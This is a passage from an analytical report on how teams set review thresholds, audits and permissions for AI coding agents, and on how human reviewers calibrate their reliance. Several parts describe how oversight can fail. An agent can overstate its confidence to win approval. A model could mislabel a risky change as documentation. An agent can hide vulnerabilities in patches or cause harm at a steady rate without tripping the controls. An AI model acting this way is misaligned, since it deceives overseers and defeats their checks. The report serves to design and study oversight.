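If a fault costs $2,000, a $40 check is worth its cost unless the probability of failure is below 40/2,000, or 2%. The coding model's score of 0.935 implies a failure probability of 6.5%, so merging one of its changes unread costs $130 on average. If a fault costs $1 million, the threshold drops to 4 in 100,000. By the 3/*n* rule, the team would need about 75,000 clean tasks to support the claim that the model's failure rate is below that threshold, which is more than seven years of its output.

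Testing whether a model's stated confidence is accurate is harder still. *The Verification Tax* (2026) finds that if the required precision tightens along with the error rate ε, the number of tests needed grows at least as fast as 1/ε². A tenfold fall in the error rate then requires at least a hundred times as many tests.

Under the cost rule, the team should review all 200 weekly changes, because spending $8,000 would prevent an average loss of $26,000. But it has time for only 50. Until the company pays for more reviews, each half hour spent on one change could have prevented a loss from another, so the team should start with the changes that have the highest *pL*.

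### Checks that miss faults

If a check catches only a share *d* of the faults, it saves *dpL*, and the threshold for *p* rises to *c*/(*dL*). The best AI reviewer in the study by Shen and colleagues caught 55% of wrong patches. At that rate, a $40 check against a $2,000 loss pays only when *p* is above 3.6%. If an AI review costs $1 and is the only check available, it pays when *p* is above 0.09%, ignoring the cost of false alarms. Cheap review can therefore be worthwhile even when it misses many faults. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's review model reads every internal pull request. The same underlying model writes and reviews code, so the reviewer may miss the same faults as the writer.

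A check has value only if its result can change what the overseer does. With the average error rates that Shen and colleagues found, an AI reviewer's approval would lower the coding model's failure probability from 6.5% to 4.3%, and a rejection would raise it to 25%. Both are above 2%, so a team with time to review everything would do so regardless of the verdict. A team that can review only 50 of the 200 changes can use the verdict to choose which ones. The AI would reject about 21 changes, and those would contain about five faults, compared with one or two in 21 changes chosen at random.

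The overseer can also decline to use the model's work. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act on stored facts, such as a customer's address. An agent might reasonably ship printed documents to a 60-day-old address without checking it, but should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. The paper proves that as the stakes rise, the best choice can change from proceeding to verifying, and then to abstaining without verifying.

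Suppose the coding team can merge a change unread, review it, or have a programmer do the work instead. A review costs $40 and gives the right verdict 90% of the time, for both sound and faulty changes, and using the programmer costs an extra $400. At a failure probability of 6.5%, the team should merge unread if a fault would cost less than about $1,700, review if it would cost between $1,700 and $46,000, and use the programmer if it would cost more. A change that passes review still has a 0.8% chance of being faulty, and above $46,000 that risk is large enough to justify the programmer's extra cost. The calculation assumes the programmer's work has no faults, so it overstates the benefit of handing over the job.

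### Using the mean or the lower bound

The team can estimate the failure probability *p* from the mean of the beta curve or from the lower credible bound on reliability. For the coding model, the mean gives 6.5% and the bound gives 12%. If a fault costs $500, the threshold for review is 8%, so the team would merge the code without review if it used the mean, but would review it if it used the bound.

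Using the mean minimises average cost, because the expected loss is proportional to *p*. But an error in the estimate affects every change the model makes, so it doesn't average out over the week. At $500 each, 13 faults cost $6,500 and 24 cost $12,000. A company that could absorb the first loss but not the second has reason to use the bound.

For a $1 million risk, the team should use the bound from a flat prior, which requires the full 75,000 clean tasks. The mean failure rate falls to 4 in 100,000 after about 25,000 clean tasks with a flat prior, but after only 48 with a prior that also counts as two outcomes and assumes a base success rate of 0.999.

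### What the team stops learning

A review catches faults and adds an outcome to the model's record. A change that the team merges unread usually adds nothing to that record, so if the team stops reviewing because the score is high, the score stays high even if the model gets worse. Overrating a model is therefore harder to discover than underrating it, because an overseer who underrates it keeps checking and eventually notices the mistake.

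Random audits keep providing evidence about a model. Suppose the team audits 10% of changes, and a previously faultless model starts introducing faults in 10% of them. If audits catch every fault, each change has a 1% chance of being both faulty and audited, so the team first catches a fault after 100 changes on average, with a 5% chance that it takes more than about 300. By the first catch, about nine faults will have gone undetected on average. If audits catch only 55% of faults, the average wait rises to 182 changes.

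The number of faults missed before the model is caught, about nine, doesn't depend on how often it fails. A model that fails on one task in 1,000 takes 10,000 tasks to catch instead of 100, but it still gets about nine faults past the team first. Nine faults cost $18,000 at $2,000 each and $9 million at $1 million each. Audits are therefore a reasonable way to monitor ordinary coding but a poor defence against a single disastrous act.

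The same reasoning gives a rough audit rate. If such a decline happens once every *N* changes, auditing a share *a* costs *ac* per change, and the faults that slip through cost about *L*/(*aN*) per change. The total is lowest when

*a* = √(*L* / *cN*).

If the loss is $2,000, a review costs $40 and one decline occurs every 10,000 changes (about once a year), the best audit rate is 7%. The formula assumes that the team reacts to the first fault. A model that always makes a few mistakes needs more audits, because one fault is weak evidence of a decline.

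The team learns less from a partial audit when the change is large. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a verifier who checks a fixed number of claims at random in work that contains many. As the work gets longer, a faulty piece can become more likely to pass, and passing is then weaker evidence of quality. The median Claude Code change in Kraishan's sample was 495 lines. A reviewer who read 100 of those lines at random would miss a fault confined to one line about 80% of the time.

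### Correcting for which changes the team reviews

The team will probably review risky changes more often than others, which distorts a simple success rate. Suppose that in one week it reviews all 30 changes that look risky and finds 6 faults, then audits 17 of the other 170 and finds 1. That is 7 faults in 47 reviews, or 15%. But each audited change represents ten, so the estimate for all 200 changes is 6 + 10 = 16 faults, or 8%. Dividing each outcome by its chance of being observed is called inverse probability weighting. The estimate is unbiased but noisy. It would have been 3% if the one faulty change found by the audit had been clean, so the team should combine data from several weeks.

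*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete procedure on this idea. Each decision has a confidence score, which can come from any source, such as a second model. The overseer reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and spot-checks the others at rate γ. The aim is to let no more than a share α of all errors escape review.

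When a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises by η(1 − γ − α)/γ, where η sets the step size. When a review finds an error in a decision that was already below the threshold, the threshold falls by ηα. With α and γ both at 0.1, a spot-checked error moves the threshold 80 times as far as an error found below it, because a spot-checked error suggests that about nine others were missed.

Gibbs and colleagues proved that the share of errors escaping review differs from α by at most

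(1/η + 1/γ) / *n*,

where *n* is the expected number of errors so far. The proof doesn't assume that the confidence scores are accurate or that the model stays the same. Poor scores just lead to more reviews. If the scores carry no information, letting only 10% of errors escape means reviewing about 90% of changes, far more than the coding team can manage.

The guarantee also tightens slowly. With η and γ at 0.1 and 13 faults a week, the team would need about 31 weeks to reduce the possible gap to five percentage points. Updating the threshold once per batch of 200 changes makes the bound about 100 times weaker. For models that rarely fail, Gibbs and colleagues offer another version that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. With the same settings, that share can exceed its target by at most one percentage point after 2,000 changes.

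Both versions assume that a review always finds the fault. If reviews caught only 55% of faults, about half of all faults would get through even with a target of 10%. In tests on 7,040 answers to harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers that escaped human review stayed close to the target. On a smaller set that included attempts to fool automated judges, the share was slightly above the target for two of the three methods.

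### Permissions by type of task

The cost rule gives a different threshold for each kind of work. The table uses invented losses and the coding model's record, in which 50 of 52 non-payment changes and 7 of 8 payment changes were sound.

| Kind of change | Loss from a fault | Review pays above | Estimated failure rate | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | $50 | 80% | 5.6% | Merge unread, with a few audits |
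| Ordinary code | $2,000 | 2% | 5.6% | Review as many as time allows, some at random |
| Payments | $20,000 | 0.2% | 20% | Review every change |
| Deleting customer records | $1 million | 0.004% | Below 1% after 300 clean tasks | No access |

No single threshold suits every kind of change. If the team merged everything unchecked once the overall score reached 0.90, each payment change would carry an expected loss of $4,000. If it required a score of 0.99, it would spend $40 checking each documentation change to prevent an average loss of $2.80.

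About 27 of the 200 weekly changes involve payments. Reviewing all of them leaves 23 reviews for the other 173 changes, and most of those reviews should go to ordinary code. The team should classify changes by the files they touch, since a model that labels its own work could get a payment change through by labeling it as documentation.

The estimate for payments rests on only eight changes, but even a much lower failure rate would lead to the same decision.

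OpenAI uses graded permissions for its coding agent, Codex. The agent can act freely inside a sandbox (a restricted environment), and an automated reviewer judges its requests to go beyond it. In a sample of internal use from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of those requests, and 99.93% of all actions went ahead, which implies that about 8% of actions needed a review. These figures measure convenience rather than safety. OpenAI tests safety separately on artificial cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

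### When to return to full checking

Factory inspectors have long used rules for moving between full checking and sampling. Hryniewicz describes a plan that Harold Dodge published in 1943. The inspector checks every item until *i* in a row are good, then checks only a fraction *f* of the items, and returns to checking every item after finding a bad one.

The plan needs no trust score, but the amount of checking adjusts to the quality of the work. The table shows long-run averages for a steady model with *i* = 28 and *f* = 0.1, assuming reviews catch every fault immediately and the team repairs each one.

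| True fault rate | Share of changes reviewed | Faults merged per 200 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 32% | 6.8 |
| 10% | 68% | 6.4 |
| 20% | 98% | 0.7 |

A model with a 20% fault rate lets fewer faults through than one with a 5% rate, because it rarely leaves full checking. But at 5% the team would already have to review 64 changes a week, 14 more than it has time for. A milder plan in an ASTM standard brings back full checking only when two bad items occur too close together. This suits a useful model that makes occasional honest mistakes.

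The US military standard *MIL-STD-1916* adds two other triggers: a change in the product's configuration or production conditions, and an interruption of more than three operating days. For an AI model, a new version, new instructions or new tools would count as a change of configuration. The developer may also have altered the model during a break, though the break itself wouldn't degrade it.

After a critical defect, the standard also requires inspectors to go back and check everything since the last good item. With 10% of changes audited, that would cover about nine unread changes. If the model had been failing on 10% of its work, about nine faults would already have been merged, and the unread changes checked would contain only about one of them. The coding team should therefore look further back, ideally to the last time the model's version or instructions changed.

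### When approval depends on the model's own confidence

A team short of review time might ask the model how confident it is and review only the changes it is unsure about. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, show how this can encourage overclaiming. In their model, an agent knows its true chance of success *p* and reports a confidence *r*. It loses *w*(*r* − *p*)² for inaccuracy, where *w* is the weight on honest reporting, and gains *A* if the overseer approves its action. If approval requires a confidence of at least *m*, an agent below that level gains by exaggerating whenever

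*A* > *w*(*m* − *p*)².

With a threshold of 0.98 and a true success rate of 0.935, the right-hand side is 0.002*w*, so a reward for approval equal to 0.2% of the weight on honesty is enough to make the agent exaggerate.

The trilemma is that when an agent's most useful action falls below the threshold, the agent has to overstate its confidence, choose a safer action or accept a human review. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The result about exaggeration is more informative because it shows how small an incentive can cause problems.

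An overseer who knows the incentives can compensate by setting the threshold at the required success rate plus √(*A*/*w*). If *A*/*w* is 0.0001 and the requirement is 0.98, a threshold of 0.99 lets through exactly the agents that meet the requirement. For that requirement, the method stops working when *A*/*w* exceeds 0.0004, because an agent just below the requirement then gains even by claiming it is certain to succeed. The method also assumes that approval is worth the same on every task.

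Lovén and colleagues tested the theory by generating up to 32 answers per task with a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and selecting the one with the highest payoff. They estimated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its words. When the payoff included a large reward for clearing the threshold, the average squared error of the confidence was 41% higher than when they selected for accuracy alone. On tasks the model usually failed, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence just above the threshold, compared with 19% without selection. The results held for two other small models. But the researchers built the reward into the selection rule, so the experiment doesn't show that training would make a model exaggerate its confidence.

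The coding team's trust score avoids this particular incentive because it comes from reviewed outcomes, so the model can't raise it by sounding sure. Gibbs and colleagues' procedure may use the model's stated confidence, but its guarantee on escaped errors holds even if the model exaggerates, though more review is then needed.

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which give up some autonomy. The overseer can enforce honest reports and send tasks below the threshold to a competent person, or a separate critic can report the confidence, provided it gains nothing from approval and has as much information about the chance of success as the agent. The second condition is hard to meet, since an AI reviewer that misses 45% of wrong patches lacks that information.

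### Guarantees without a trust score

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, limit an agent's rate of harmful actions without estimating its reliability. The agent proposes several actions, including a safe fallback such as doing nothing. A group of weaker models scores each one, and an action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and the fallback's. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

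usefulness − λ × penalty.

After each action, λ changes by η(loss − α), where the loss is between 0 and 1 and α is the target rate. The system becomes more cautious after harm and less cautious after safe actions.

Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss after *t* actions exceeds α by at most a constant divided by *t*, even if an adversary chooses the tasks. The proof requires a fallback that never causes harm, overseers whose scores distinguish the fallback from every other action, and a loss that the system observes after every action. The coding team doesn't meet the last condition because it learns nothing about most unread changes.

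Faults discovered late also weaken the bound, because a delay of up to *D* actions adds *D*/*t* to it after *t* actions. The coding team makes about 860 changes in thirty days, so a thirty-day delay alone would still allow an excess of about eight percentage points after a year. Random audits could supply unbiased estimates of the missing losses, but at a 10% audit rate the paper's bound for noisy feedback would add about 12 percentage points after 10,000 changes.

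The true outcomes were available in the experiments. For each of 300 coding problems, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches, and half the time the researchers told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. The scores came from ten reviews by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Rule | Vulnerable patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback patch | 0% | 12.0% |
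| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but it gave up much of the possible improvement for safety. At a target of 5%, it kept only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that the most thorough patches gained over the fallback.

The target also permits a steady rate of harm. With a 5% target, one harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 safe actions lower it, so an agent can cause harm once in every 20 actions indefinitely, much like Salehi-Abari and White's con-man. The limit applies to the average loss, and Overman and Bayati say the method isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes.

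### When the model chooses whether to ask

An earlier paper, *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), lets the agent decide when to request oversight. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, while a human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can correct the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees in the same step.

If the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the human provably can't lose by it, as long as two conditions hold. A single function must capture how each player's choices affect that player's own payoff, and apart from that shared function, the human must not benefit from being asked. Giving both players the same reward satisfies both conditions, but then the result is almost automatic, because anything that helps the agent helps the human by definition.

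The guarantee weakens quickly when the rewards differ. Suppose each player's reward is a shared amount plus a private part of at most κ per step. If the agent benefits from switching to acting alone, that switch can reduce the human's total reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward. At γ = 0.99, that is 400κ, so a small disagreement at each step could add up to a large loss for the human.

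In the main experiment, Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model on simulated tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. One copy played the agent and the other played the human. After training, the agent asked the human at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The training reward penalised harm at steps the researchers had marked as risky, so the agent had much better feedback than a coding team could provide. A real person might also fail to check a step when asked.

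The model gives the human no way to step in unless the agent asks. The coding team can step in unasked because it controls what gets merged. It can let the AI request extra reviews, which may reveal faults the trust score would miss, while keeping its random audits and the block on deleting records regardless of those requests.

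## Whether human overseers follow the score

The checking rules work only if reviewers follow them. Suppose the coding team's reviewers can see the model's trust score of 0.935, which implies a 6.5% chance that the next change is faulty. A reviewer who has just approved 40 changes without finding a fault may feel almost certain that the next one is sound and only skim it. A colleague who spent the weekend repairing one of the model's mistakes may closely check even a trivial change, such as a new button label.

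Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, call trust appropriate when the probability a person assigns to an agent meeting some standard equals the real probability. A reviewer's trust should therefore be compared with the model's true reliability, not its trust score. A reviewer may have good reason to depart from the score. For example, if the developer changed the model this morning, the score describes the old version, so it makes sense to read more carefully. Zahedi and colleagues add that people may lose trust in an agent that succeeds by a method they can't follow, or that seems to have a goal of its own. A count of successes doesn't measure either of these.

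### How people's trust rises and falls

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, adapted the beta formula to predict how much trust people report. Each person has a starting total α for successes and β for failures, a weight *w* for each success and a weight *v* for each failure. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the predicted trust is

(α + *wr*) / (α + β + *wr* + *vs*).

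Setting all four numbers to 1 gives the score from the Beta Reputation System.

The formula reproduces three patterns found in earlier experiments. A person's trust depends heavily on what it was a moment ago, because the totals carry over. Failures usually affect trust more than successes do, because *v* is larger than *w* for most people. Trust also becomes more stable with experience, because each new outcome is a smaller part of a growing total.

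A stronger reaction to failures is not in itself a mistake. After 57 successes in 60, the ordinary beta score falls 14.5 times as far after a failure as it rises after a success. The unequal weights are what make a person's trust inaccurate. If the model's true reliability is *B*, trust eventually settles at

*Bw* / [*Bw* + (1 − *B*)*v*],

which equals *B* only if the weights are equal. With *w* = 20 and *v* = 50, values that Guo and Yang use as an illustration, a reviewer of a model that is right 95% of the time ends up with a trust of 0.88. This reviewer behaves as if 11.6% of changes were faulty instead of 5%. For faults that cost $500, that is above the 8% threshold for review, so the reviewer keeps checking changes that the team should merge unread. More experience doesn't help, whereas the Beta Reputation System's score approaches the true rate as evidence accumulates.

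Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission. Participants steered four drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images. Each task had its own display, and participants could see only one at a time. A detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable warned them of threats, and they reported their trust in it after every trial.

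Guo and Yang predicted a person's trust from the other 38 people's data, the person's first ten reports and then one report in every ten trials. Their model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The comparison somewhat favours their model, because they removed inputs about people's behaviour from the older ones so that all three used only the detector's record.

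Some participants didn't fit the pattern. The "oscillators" had trust that swung widely, and four "disbelievers" reported hardly any trust throughout. A better record probably wouldn't persuade a disbeliever to check less. The experiment also lasted only about an hour and gave people the result of each trial immediately, which code review rarely does.

### Measuring reliance

People may not act in line with the trust they report, so many studies measure reliance directly. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

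Researchers usually ask people for their own answer, show them the AI's and let them change their minds. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, reliance can't be inferred when the two answers agree, because the person would have given that answer anyway. When the answers differ, researchers calculate two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer when it was right and their own was wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

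Suppose two of the team's reviewers each judge the same 100 changes as sound or faulty, then see the second AI model's verdicts. Each reviewer initially disagrees with the AI on 20 changes, and the AI is right on 12 of those.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Switched when the AI was wrong | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.75 | 1.00 |
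| Relative self-reliance | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong verdicts on the 20 disputed changes | 7 | 1 |

Both reviewers end up agreeing with the AI on 93 changes, but A makes seven times as many mistakes on the disputed ones. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of reliance, especially when the AI is usually right. Someone who approves all 200 of the coding model's weekly changes without reading them makes the right decision on about 187 and catches none of the 13 faults.

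*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two kinds of loss, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and the other from failing to tell good advice from bad. Both reviewers followed the AI on 13 of the 20 disputed changes, so the difference between them comes entirely from how well each told good advice from bad. A general warning to trust the AI less would make reviewer A follow it less often, but wouldn't help A choose when to follow it.

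### What a displayed confidence changes

One remedy is to show people how confident the AI is in each answer. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* and found that people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their trust was better calibrated, but their decisions were no more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) attributes this lack of improvement to people also struggling with the cases the AI was unsure about.

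This complicates the coding team's choice of what to review. Suppose an unusual change has a 20% chance of being faulty, but a reviewer would find only a fifth of such faults. A routine change has a 6% chance of being faulty, and the reviewer would find nine-tenths of those faults. If each missed fault costs $2,000, reviewing the unusual change saves $80 on average and reviewing the routine one saves $108. A team that sent its reviewers only the lowest-confidence changes would waste some of their time.

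Later studies also give little reason to rely on displayed confidence alone. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, Rechkemmer and Yin found that the accuracy people observe affects their acceptance of AI answers more than stated confidence does. The paper also reports that hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer. Explanations worked better when they cited specific evidence from the question, increasing appropriate switching by 12%.

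Explanations don't always help, though. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions with 37.0% accuracy alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and then 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they gained only about a third of what they could have gained by always following it. The experiment was small (its test statistics imply about 27 participants), but it is a direct example of people knowing an AI's track record and not acting on it.

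### Comparing human and machine trust during work

A system could instead estimate a person's trust while they work and intervene when it differs from the trust the AI deserves. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that does this and tested it with 15 people on hiring, financial and legal tasks, recording 144 steps.

The chatbot uses subjective logic to estimate how much a person trusts it, based on whether they accept each answer (about 85% of the weight) and how they rate it. A separate estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness combines positive and negative evidence. If the person's trust exceeds this estimate by more than a threshold (0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task), the system records over-trust and shows a fixed warning to verify the output carefully. If their trust is lower by the same margin, it records under-trust and encourages them to rely on the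 chatbot.

The researchers sometimes planted flaws in the answers without telling the participants. The estimate of human trust didn't change after 16 of 25 such flaws. Participants were also no more likely to change their trust when warned than when not warned. Trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 over-trust steps where the warning appeared without any change to the chatbot's instructions, and on 19 of 29 steps where the two estimates roughly agreed and no warning appeared.

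One possible reason is that warnings were too common. At the thresholds Ding and colleagues chose, the system would have recorded over-trust or under-trust on 103 of the 144 steps, and a message that appears on most steps is easy to ignore. Some of those warnings were false. The chatbot's trustworthiness score started at 0.925, its underlying model's score on a general knowledge benchmark, while participants' trust started at 0.66 on average. All 15 sessions therefore began with recorded under-trust, before anyone had used the chatbot. The coding team could avoid this by basing the starting trustworthiness score on its own reviewed changes.

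Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between human trust and the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness on all six over-trust steps where Ding and colleagues tried it. Adding an explanation narrowed it on one of four. The corrections worked by raising the trustworthiness estimate, since human trust rose on only three of those six steps. But the researchers chose when to correct an answer and counted each correction as positive evidence, so the result partly follows from their scoring. They say the study can't show what caused any change in trust. The results still suggest that the coding team should fix a flaw where it can instead of relying on a warning about it.

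### Learning whose opinion to follow

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose advising people case by case with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses among options based on the circumstances and learns from the resulting reward. Their algorithm uses the details of a case and the opinions of the human and the AI to estimate the best answer, and marks each opinion as one to trust or distrust.

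They ran it on recorded decisions from three earlier studies, which covered speed dating, the risk that released defendants would violate the terms of their release, and the diagnosis of growths in the colon. They report that it raised reward by 10% to 38%. In the medical data, 21 specialists judged videos of 504 growths. When the rewards are converted into accuracy, the specialists were right 80% of the time alone and 85% with the AI's advice. The AI was right 87% of the time and the best bandit 96%.

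Some of that gain may come from repetition, because the data contain 8,619 diagnoses, or about 17 per growth, and the algorithm may have learned to recognise particular growths from details such as the AI's confidence. The choice of algorithm also mattered a lot. A version based on decision trees did worse than the specialists alone on the medical data but was the best of the three on the defendant data.

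Nobody saw the advice while making a decision, so the results show what people could gain by following it but not whether they would follow it. The method also needs the outcome of each decision immediately, and the coding team can't get it that soon.

### Counting shared evidence twice

A person can also give an AI's advice the wrong weight because the advice repeats what they already know. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model someone who combines their own evidence with an AI's. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Someone who ignores the overlap counts the shared evidence twice.

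Suppose a human reviewer and an AI reviewer each start from even odds and conclude that a change has an 88% chance of being sound. If their evidence were independent, combining it would give a probability of 98.2%. If they are equally well informed but share half their evidence (λ = 0.5), each should get a weight of 1/(1 + λ), or two-thirds, which gives 93.5%. A human reviewer who counts the shared evidence twice estimates the risk at 1.8%, just below the 2% threshold for a $2,000 fault, and merges the change, although the real risk is 6.5%.

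In the model, a weak AI can make such a person less accurate than they would be alone. If the person gives the AI full weight, this can happen once more than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with theirs. At 90% overlap, the person loses accuracy unless the AI has at least 80% as much evidence as they do. Trusting the AI less helps somewhat, because it reduces the weight of the repeated evidence.

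Kong and colleagues then analysed 2,199 answers to multiple-choice questions from the ChatBench experiment. Participants answered alone before seeing a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both now old models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of person with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy of AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Estimated overlap | 7% | 13% |
| Effect of calibrating trust | +2.6 points | −1.4 points |

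The data rule out the possibility that people ignore overlap completely, but there was too little overlap to show how well people allow for it. The larger error was trusting the AI too little, as people gave it only about a quarter of the ideal weight. That figure probably exaggerates the mistake, because Kong and colleagues based the ideal weight on how often the AI got each question right over up to 50 attempts, which participants could not have known.

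The last row of the table comes from a simulated rule that chose between the two answers using the person's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for participants, and did better than they did. With Llama, it did worse than participants, probably because they could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. An overseer who reads a change may know something that no score includes, so forcing people to follow the score could lower accuracy.

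If people give AI too little weight, exaggerating its confidence could compensate. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a study in which showing an AI as more confident than it was improved people's accuracy. Such exaggeration would be risky in oversight, because a reviewer who already trusted the AI fully would miss more faults.

### Do experienced users check less because they should?

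People using coding agents have more at stake than people taking a quiz. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

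Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Users who don't approve each action in advance have to interrupt a bad one instead of rejecting it, so some increase would occur even if people were watching less closely. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety, and in 17% of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

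Rising approval rates could reflect either calibrated trust or habit. The two should lead to different responses when a request is dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

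A calibrated user would also become less wary after 50 safe requests, but probably not by that much. With a flat prior, the chance that the next request is dangerous is then 1/52, or 1.9%. Reading a command for ten seconds costs about $0.22 at the team's review rate. If a dangerous command would cost $2,000 and the reader would recognise it, reading is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 0.011%. The estimate falls that low after about 9,000 safe requests. Someone who answers 100 requests a day reaches that number in 90 working days, so a long-standing user might reasonably stop reading routine commands, but a tester in the middle of a first session has no such record.

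The experiment has weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects and risked little by approving commands without checking them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who had reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic was also using the results to promote an automatic replacement for these approvals. Even so, a 5% detection rate looks much more like habit than calibrated trust.

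The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding human approval would have helped very little, because people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. If people's mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. As in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiment, people were least useful where the AI needed help.

People scrutinise some requests much more closely than others. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Users may reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, so these figures don't measure how well people detect danger. But they suggest that people exercise more judgement when asked to make a few substantial decisions than when asked to make hundreds of small ones.

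Habit can also distort the trust score. Suppose 10% of the coding model's changes are faulty. Reviewers who catch 90% of faults record a success rate of 0.91. If they get careless and catch only half, the recorded rate rises to 0.95, although the model hasn't changed. The team then reviews fewer changes because the score has gone up.

The team could plant known faults to find out how many its reviewers catch. Two faulty changes a week would take an hour of review time. If reviewers found 10 of the first 20, the team could be 95% confident that they catch between 30% and 70% of faults of that kind. This estimate is rough, but it would be enough to show that the score is too high.

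### When there is no right answer

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to treating calibrated trust as the general goal. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI correctly says that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker's trust in the AI was justified, but the more important decision was whether to take the shortest path, wait or turn back.

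Benk and Sokol argue that calibration suits "small-world" problems, where the options, goals and possible outcomes are known. In "large-world" problems, people may not know what they want or which options exist, so there is no correct answer to measure the AI against. They propose that the AI help people structure such decisions and choose a strategy, instead of only offering an answer to accept or reject.

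Most of the coding team's reviews are small-world problems. For example, a change either leaks customer data or doesn't, even if nobody finds out for a month. The team can calibrate with delayed and imperfect checks as long as it can estimate their error rates, although Benk and Sokol say that calibration requires an oracle to judge correctness. Success is less clear in other reviews. Maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged, and Codex is either the best or the worst of five agents depending on whether faults mean reverts or later fixes. So a trust score measures reliability only under the team's chosen definition of success.

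The objection is stronger for decisions such as whether to rewrite the payment system. The team may never learn what would have happened otherwise, and its members may disagree about what they want from a rewrite. The team could still check and score some of the AI's claims, such as how long the work will take and how many payments will fail during the change, but the score won't show whether a rewrite is worthwhile. The high rejection rate for plans also fits Benk and Sokol's view that people can contribute more by deciding what to do than by approving each step.

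They concede that judging a decision by its process is difficult, since few people would call the hiker's choice a success after the injury. They also don't claim that trust is irrelevant. The evidence on approvals points to a more immediate difficulty in small-world problems, which is that most people can still approve a plainly dangerous command.

Benk and Sokol also warn that an AI may change its users' preferences, and so change the standard they judge it by. Reviewers who read the coding model's work every day may come to accept code they would once have rejected. The model's score would then rise even though its work hadn't improved. To detect this, the team could keep 30 code changes from its first reviews and occasionally ask reviewers who haven't seen them to judge them again.

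## Trust scores used by one AI on another

Besides reviewing some changes itself, the coding team could have several AI models review every change and vote on whether to merge it. A program would weight each vote by the reviewer's trust score, then merge or reject the change based on the result. A company could use the same method to choose automatically among several agents' answers to one question.

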